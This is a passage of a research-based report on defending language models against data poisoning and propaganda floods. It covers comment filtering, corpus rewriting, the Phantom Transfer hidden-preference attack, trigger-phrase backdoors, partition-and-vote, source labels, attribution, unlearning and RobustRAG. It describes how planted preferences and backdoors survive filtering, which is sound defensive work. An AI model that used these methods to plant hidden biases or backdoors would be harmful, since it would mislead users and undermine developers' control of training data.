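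Filtering a training corpus also wouldn't change answers that a chatbot bases on live web search. Some of the answers in the NewsGuard audit that Bergmanis and colleagues cite were based on such searches.

### Comments and changes between crawls

A planted comment gets around a blocklist because it appears on someone else's page. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments when they extract a page's text, or filter comments separately from the article. This looks practical because 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, a common publishing system. A tool that recognised WordPress comment sections would cover most of those pages.

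Removing all comments would stop a flood of comments but not a flood of new websites. It also wouldn't work on forums, where users' posts are the main content, and it would discard a lot of genuine discussion. A milder option is to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people post. A private WordPress site that the researchers set up with default settings accepted automated comments without a login.

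Graf and colleagues also propose comparing snapshots of the same page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. This would reveal a sudden increase in comments on old pages. But honest readers also comment between crawls, and a new propaganda article has no earlier version to compare it with. The researchers did not test any of these proposals.

According to the NSA guidance, looking at changes may not be a reliable way to judge ordinary web pages, because there is "no realistic bound" on how much a page can change between versions. Comparison works better when a trusted original exists, which a newly crawled page lacks. Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the content, so someone who buys an expired domain can replace what a developer will download. The guidance says an effective attack like this can cost as little as $60. The dataset's publisher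 can prevent it by recording a hash, a short code calculated from the original file, because any change to the file produces a different code.

### Rewriting the corpus

Graf and colleagues simulated the rewriting of web pages by a language model and tested four kinds of planted text. They inserted each kind into pages that had passed all the filters, split the pages into paragraphs of up to 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

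| Planted text | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Harmful answer to a request | 70.0% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |
| Trigger phrase added to a harmful request | 6.7% |
| Random characters meant to cause gibberish | 1.2% |
| Question repeated word for word | 1.0% |

The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted relies on random text and an exact trigger, so rewriting would probably stop it. Propaganda mostly survives, because a faithful rewrite is supposed to keep the page's claims.

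The 65.3% may overstate what reaches a finished chatbot. Only 34.3% of the rewritten documents kept the question-and-answer form, and in the researchers' training experiments, planted text without labels such as "Q" and "A" had no lasting effect on the largest model after post-training. But rewriting also turns clumsy propaganda into encyclopaedia-style prose. In the experiments with conflicting biographies, models favoured newspaper style and correct spelling, so a rewritten falsehood might be more convincing than the original. Graf and colleagues did not train models on the rewritten pages, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

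The order of the steps also matters. Rewriting can turn identical copies into differently worded documents, so a developer should remove duplicates first.

The model that does the rewriting can introduce its own bias. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), researchers gave a model a preference for an animal, had it paraphrase unrelated text, and trained another model on the result. The second model could pick up the preference even after strict filtering. The effect was strong for two of the five preferences tested, weak for two and not significant for one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect with a preference for tigers. These were small experiments on fine-tuning, and no one appears to have tested whether a preference would spread through a whole rewritten corpus.

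### Planted preferences that survive filtering

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, showed that someone who controls fine-tuning data can hide a preference for something in text that never mentions it. They had a model write short answers to ordinary requests, subtly conveying a liking for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Other models trained on these answers developed the same preference.

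The researchers tried 11 defences. Two of the main filters caught every example in a set of conventional backdoor data, but no more than 6% of the hidden examples. This was true even when the researchers told the filter how the attack worked and which subject it promoted.

Paraphrasing helped more than the paper's phrase "marginal reductions" suggests. When the researchers removed a random tenth of the data, GPT-4.1 named the promoted subject as its favourite 57% of the time, averaged over the four subjects. When another model had paraphrased every answer, the average was 39%. For Stalin, the rate was 33% with random removal and 8% with paraphrasing.

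This attack is a greater danger to companies that buy or borrow fine-tuning data than to those that train on web pages. In the main tests, every training example was poisoned, and success depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples. Someone flooding the web would find it hard to make their text a large share of a corpus. A propagandist also usually wants to spread a specific claim, which has to appear in the text, where a filter can look for it.

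### Costs and objections

Filters can do the most damage in small languages, which are also the easiest to flood. TildeOpen's developers could remove 5% of their Russian documents and still have 77.5 billion tokens, but they had only about ten million distinct tokens for Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia. Government-controlled outlets supply 10.4% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, and those pages include both propaganda and everyday vocabulary that is hard to find elsewhere. A developer could limit the loss by giving such pages less weight instead of deleting them.

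Filters can also remove minority views. A topic filter that removes LGBT subjects from Russian text to exclude hostile propaganda also removes what gay Russians have written about their own lives. Quality classifiers and site ratings do this less directly, but they may unintentionally remove much of the text from a community that writes informally or on small websites.

Someone also has to decide what counts as propaganda. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) justifies the EU's ban on certain Russian outlets by their role in supporting the invasion of Ukraine and by the Russian leadership's "permanent direct or indirect control" over them. It is easier to establish who controls an outlet than whether each of its articles is true, but filtering by control also removes accurate articles. A list based on control can also include outlets that its compilers might want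 to keep. For example, Li and colleagues' list of government-controlled media includes the US Agency for Global Media.

Governments may also disagree with one another. The NSA guidance cites an executive order telling US government bodies to develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and critics could use that wording against a filter like TildeOpen's. A developer can at least publish its lists and methods, as Bergmanis and colleagues did in part, so others can object to particular choices.

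Removing a state's media may also leave a model with little information on subjects that few other sources cover. According to DFRLab, there is little non-Russian reporting on the claims about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Suppose 100 documents discuss such a claim and all support it. If a filter catches 85, the model can still learn about the claim only from documents that support it. A perfect filter would leave nothing about the claim in the training data, so the model might not recognise it when a search returned a page that made it. Filtering works much better when accurate documents exist. If 20 of the 100 had rebutted the claim, removing 85% of the other 80 would leave 12 in favour and 20 against.

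### Official guidance and EU law

The NSA guidance is the most detailed official advice on protecting training data, though it isn't binding. It tells organisations to check datasets before using them, record where the data came from, remove duplicates and look for anomalies. It tells those that can't do this not to use web-crawled data until there are better ways of establishing trust. The agencies admit that they cannot prescribe exact methods for filtering out malicious text, and call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

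They also advise adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples. This should help when two sides give different answers to the same question, but less so against a backdoor, because Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text barely weakened the backdoor they tested.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. The law firm Pinsent Masons says this means the largest domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The EU has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August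 2027 to comply.

The summaries could expose a large flood from a single site. In the sample of Common Crawl described above, only about one domain in 800 had more than 1,000 documents, so a site with tens of thousands of articles should easily make the top 10%. If the flood were spread over thousands of small sites, they might not make the list, and small companies' lists are much shorter because they are limited to 1,000 domains. The rule also doesn't require companies to filter their data, only to disclose its sources.

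The EU AI Act sets stricter duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, including measures against data poisoning where appropriate. An amendment has delayed many of these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for systems listed in the Act's Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

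Bergmanis and colleagues describe blocking sanctioned domains as a legal obligation, but it is unclear how far EU sanctions apply to training data. According to the European Commission (2023), the ban on RT and other outlets covers anyone who broadcasts their content, or helps to do so, as part of a commercial or professional activity. In July 2026, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the ban also covers individuals who post such content on a website funded by donations (*Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)*, 2026). The court applied the ban broadly and considered the size of the audience and the amount of content irrelevant, according to The Public's *EU court has banned the distribution of Russia Today*.

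That case concerned a website rather than a model. A model that reproduces an RT article for users comes closer to broadcasting it than training on the article does, because training doesn't show it to anyone. The Insider reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all reproduced material from sanctioned outlets on request in tests by Reporters Without Borders in June and August.

The EU has sanctioned TigerWeb and its owner, according to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. DFRLab links the company to the Pravda network. These sanctions freeze assets and forbid EU citizens and companies to provide funds, according to the EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats*. They do not in themselves ban the network's content, so a developer that removes its articles may be doing so by choice, unless a national regulator has restricted the domains.

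## Tests of defences in training and at answer time

Filters always let some planted text through, so other defences try to limit how much that text can change an answer, either during training or when a chatbot reads web pages. Most tests of these defences have used small models, and some of the best-known results come from image recognition.

### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into many parts, trained a separate model on each, and used the models' most common answer. A fixed rule called a hash function assigned each training example to a part based only on that example's content, so a planted example could affect only one model and couldn't change where other examples went.

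Suppose a developer trains 100 models this way, and 70 answer A while 30 answer B. In the worst case, a single poisoned document switches one model's vote from A to B, which cuts A's lead of 40 by two. Twenty poisoned documents would produce a tie, so A is guaranteed to remain the most common answer against about 20. In general, the guarantee holds for a number of poisoned documents equal to about half the gap in votes between the two most common answers.

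That is little protection against a flood. If the hash function spreads 250 poisoned documents at random over 100 parts, each part has about an 8% chance (0.99 to the power of 250) of receiving none, so only about eight of the 100 models would train on clean data. Even if all 100 models agreed, the guarantee would cover at most 50 poisoned documents, and covering 250 would take at least 500 models.

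The developer could instead assign whole websites to parts, so that a site with a million articles reaches only one model. But an operator with 150 sites, the usual count for the Pravda network, would still reach about 78 of the 100 parts, and about 69 sites would reach half. To confine the operator to one part, the developer would have to know that the same operator runs all the sites, which is the problem Douceur described.

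Training on a poisoned document doesn't necessarily change a model's answer. If 250 poisoned documents were spread over 100 parts, each model would train on two or three, whereas none of the models that Souly and colleagues trained learned a backdoor from 100 poisoned documents. Partition and vote would therefore probably stop that attack, even though the guarantee doesn't cover it. If the data were split by website instead, all of a site's articles on a subject would go to the same model and probably change its answer.

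Voting helps much less when false documents outnumber true ones. If twice as many documents support the false claim as support the true one, a random split leaves the false claim ahead in most parts, and it wins the vote. In a data void, the models without planted text have no information on the subject, so they can't reliably outvote the others.

### Many small models

As the training data is split into more parts, each model in the vote has less to learn from and becomes less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured this on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and 50,000 small photographs. The last column shows how many images could be added to or removed from the training data with at least half of the test answers staying correct.

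| Images | Parts | Accuracy | Guaranteed protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 images |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 images |
| Photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 images |
| Photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 images |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | None, as fewer than half the answers were correct |

A model can learn to recognise digits from a few dozen examples but needs many more for photographs. On photographs, splitting the training data into more parts reduced both accuracy and protection. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a refinement that strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several models. But better voting schemes may not help much. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence,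 if the conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

Training many models need not take longer than training one, because each can be smaller. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained one image model in 5.3 hours and 16 narrower ones in 2.9 hours altogether. The 16 models were slower to use, taking up to two minutes to classify 50,000 images, compared with about 15 seconds for the single model.

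For a language model, the loss of ability would probably matter more than the cost. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens into 100 parts would give each model 59 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Souly and colleagues used, that is enough to train a model with about three billion parameters. With 500 parts, each model could have only about 600 million. A vote among models this small would be a poor substitute for a large chatbot.

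In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted the method to text, where changing one word can change every word after it. Their system can guarantee either that an answer stays the same or that it doesn't become a particular harmful answer. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and trained 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter assistant to choose the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples to make the system choose a different tool.

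The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the assistant before this training. But running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would avoid the delay but require far more hardware.

Guarantees for ordinary text were weaker. Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preferences into 20 parts and used them to train models with one to four billion parameters. The basic voting method with the two-billion-parameter model guaranteed that the first token would stay the same for 86% of prompts if an attacker altered one example, but for less than 10% if the attacker altered nine.

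The vote worked much better against a real attack than it was guaranteed to. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to influence what models wrote about subjects such as Tesla and immigration. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against single models but less than 6% of the time against the vote. With 20 parts, the guarantee could cover at most ten altered examples, so most of this protection was not guaranteed.

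However, all the models in each vote started from the same pretrained model. If that model had already learned a false claim from the web, every model in the vote would have learned it too.

### Labelling text with its source

The experiments with invented newspapers and random tags showed that models can learn to give more weight to text from some sources. Many web pages don't identify their source at the start, but a developer can add a source label before training.

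In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They did this for the first 90% of pretraining, then left the names out so that the model would also work without them. They tested models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. After training on 160 billion tokens, the 1.6-billion-parameter model had about the same average test score as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

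The labels also influenced the model's answers. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7% without a label, 53.6% when the prompt began with the address of the forum 4chan, and 60.9% when it began with the address of a trivia website. The made-up address factquizmaster.com also improved its score. The model evidently responds to what a name suggests, and an operator could exploit this. Gao and colleagues did not test whether labels protect a model against planted text.

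*Physics of Language Models* (2024) provides indirect evidence that defences in training could work. When seven-eighths of the training data was random junk, the model stored far less useful knowledge. Adding a special token to the useful documents reduced this loss, even though nobody told the model what the token meant. But a flood repeats a consistent message, unlike the random junk in this test.

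Other kinds of label may not help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses made training faster, but quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with labels made models worse on short prompts, because the models were less able to identify the kind of text. This could be a serious drawback for chatbots, since people often ask them short questions.

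Training a model to rely too heavily on a source is also risky. In one version of the tag experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often the reliable tag marked true statements and the unreliable tag marked false ones. When the tags were nearly always right, the model absorbed false statements with the reliable tag more than true statements with the unreliable one. A false claim that enters Wikipedia could therefore do more damage in a model trained with source labels.

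### Tracing an answer to its documents

The simplest way to look for the documents that caused a chatbot's false answer is to search its training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the document containing them changed the answer.

Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and other identifiers. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Paraphrased propaganda would probably be hard to trace for the same reason.

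A second group of methods estimates how the answer would change if a document were missing from the training data. Retraining the model without each document in turn would take far too much computation, so most of these methods use gradients, which describe how training on a document would adjust the model's weights. The methods look for documents whose adjustments would make the answer more likely.

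Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reversed the procedure in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They briefly trained a model towards and away from its own answer, then measured which training documents it had become better or worse at predicting. Their method did better than earlier ones, but they still call finding the most influential documents a fundamental open problem.

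These calculations are now possible for large models. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes software that ran several tracing methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors and compressed gradients. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) found the classical calculation unworkable at its scale and instead searched for training text similar to the answer. This search takes less computation, but a document can resemble an answer without having influenced it.

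Floods are especially hard to trace because each document has little effect on its own. In the earlier example with 600 documents for A and 400 for B, removing one A document lowers the probability of A by only 0.04 percentage points. A method that scores documents one at a time could therefore give every planted article a score close to zero, even though the articles together determine the answer. Scoring all of a website's articles as a group should help, but the developer would have to know which articles to group.

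*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) confirmed that redundant documents make tracing less accurate, and found that distracting documents do too. The tests used invented facts, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents that stated it. Scoring individual tokens and combining only each document's highest scores improved the results.

Post-training also complicates tracing, which, according to *DebugLM* (2026), becomes unstable when a model goes through several stages of training with different data and goals. The paper proposes training the model to report which dataset an answer came from. That could direct a developer to the right dataset, but if the dataset contained billions of web pages, the label would not identify a flood within it.

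### Removing what a model has learned

The most reliable way to remove a document's influence is to retrain the model without it. Researchers have also developed methods that need less computation, known as machine unlearning, which adjust the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight such methods under favourable conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computing power of the original training. In the main language test, the researchers fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They poisoned 1.5% of the examples so that a trigger word would produce a wrong judgement. None of the methods they tried on this backdoor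 matched retraining.

Results varied more for an image model. When the poison was meant to lower overall accuracy, further training on clean images raised accuracy from about 70% to 87%, close to the 89% of a retrained model. Further training usually failed against attacks on particular images. Running the training in reverse on the poisoned examples weakened those attacks, but in the test of overall accuracy it reduced the model's accuracy to chance. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success depends heavily on the type of attack.

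Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples change the model's weights more than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more training. They also move the weights in directions that clean examples barely affect, so training on more clean text does not reverse the change. This fits Tian and Rizoiu's finding that models still gave false answers about capital cities after further training on unrelated text.

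Developers would rarely have a complete list of poisoned documents. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tested partial lists when 1% of the training data was manipulated. When the researchers knew 80% of the manipulated examples, even deleting those and retraining from scratch failed to remove the harm, because the other 20% were still in the data.

The same would often be true of a flood. Suppose an operator adds 5,000 documents for B to the 600 for A and 400 for B. If the developer finds and removes 4,000 of the added documents, B still leads by 1,400 to 600.

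One unlearning method did better with incomplete information, removing a common type of backdoor from an image model when the researchers knew only 10% of the poisoned examples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved this method, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.7 percentage points to 1.4. A backdoor may be easier to remove this way because every poisoned example contains the same trigger. By contrast, removing a false account of a war could also damage the model's accurate knowledge of that war.

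It is also hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. A standard test checks whether the model still treats the deleted examples as familiar. Most of the methods did well on this test, but Pawelczyk and colleagues still found traces with a more sensitive test of their own. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that small changes to the input can reveal differences between unlearned and retrained models even when none of the data was poisoned.

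A developer who knows the false claim but not the documents it came from can train the model on accurate answers instead. Ordinary post-training also weakens some planted preferences without targeting them.

### Reading each page separately

Defences for web search can work without changing the model. The model usually reads all the retrieved pages together, so one cleverly worded page can affect how it interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each page separately and then combines the answers. If four pages support A and one planted page supports B, the result is A, however persuasive the planted page is.

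Answers in full sentences can't simply be counted, because two correct answers may use different words. One version of RobustRAG collects keywords found in many of the answers and asks the model to write a final answer from them. Another combines the probabilities the model gives to each next word after reading each page.

The researchers tested RobustRAG with Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. It reduced the success rate of attacks, including PoisonedRAG, from more than 90% to about 10%. On one set of questions about recent events, it answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for a system without the defence. However, it could guarantee correct answers under attack for only 38% of the questions.

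Reading pages separately may also fail on questions that require combining facts from several pages. *PRA-RAG* (2026) has the model read small groups instead. In its standard test, a search returns eight texts, one of them planted, and the system samples groups of three. Of the 56 possible groups, 35 leave out the planted text. If four of the eight were planted, only four groups would contain no planted text.

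Both methods depend on most of the retrieved pages being accurate. In a data void, most of them may repeat the falsehood, and a vote would then select it.

### Checking where pages come from

Counting pages is also misleading when they share a source. If eight sites copy the same TASS report, giving each page one vote counts a single piece of evidence eight times. A chatbot could instead group pages that share passages or cite the same original report, and give each group one vote. This would catch copies more easily than separately worded articles from sites that secretly share an owner.

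Similarly, Claude warned in GDI's test that it had found only Russian state media reports about Volnoye. Schuster and colleagues instead retrained a small model to be less influenced by repetition.

A system can also rank pages by the reliability of their sources, but there is little evidence that this helps. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this with reliability scores set by hand. The test used only 120 documents and ten questions, and results for two of the questions were worse with the scores than without them. The false documents were also labelled as coming from unreliable kinds of source, which someone trying to flood the web with false text would avoid.

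In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, assessed the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers. This made almost no difference to its score on a truthfulness test, which rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

### The Global Disinformation Index's exclusion list

GDI proposes that chatbots ignore websites on a regularly updated list of known state-linked operations. The blocklist would apply during search rather than training, so it could take effect as soon as someone adds a site. GDI has a stake in the idea because its main product is a Dynamic Exclusion List of news sites that it considers high-risk.

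GDI tried a list of 191 sites with Claude, comparing 34 answers given with the list and 34 given without it. The listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and one with it. But Claude agreed with the disputed claim in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to show an effect in either direction.

The claims may have reached Claude through sites that were not on the list, or Claude may have accepted the premise of the question when it found nothing better. GDI's brief doesn't show which. A list can also remove useful evidence. If Claude can't read the TASS report about Volnoye but finds a copy that doesn't name its source, it can't tell the user that the claim came from the Russian government.

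GDI calls exclusion lists a partial solution and says chatbots can safely use state-linked sites if they name the source and put its claims in context. NewsGuard made a bolder claim in a promotional press release in December 2025, saying the safeguards it presented could "completely" rid models of foreign disinformation. GDI's small test gives reason to doubt that blocking sites is enough.

### Use in public products

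Of these tools, OLMoTrace has most clearly reached the public, since the Allen Institute offers it with its Olmo models. GDI markets its exclusion list to advertisers, search companies and social media companies, but there is no public evidence that a major chatbot uses it. Claude's answer about Volnoye shows that a public chatbot can detect when reports share a source, although Anthropic may not have built a separate check for this.

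Partition and vote, RobustRAG, the unlearning methods and source labels appear to have been used as defences against planted text only in research. Researchers have tested source labels mainly as a way to train models more efficiently. Companies disclose little about how their chatbots select and combine web pages, so some may use similar methods.
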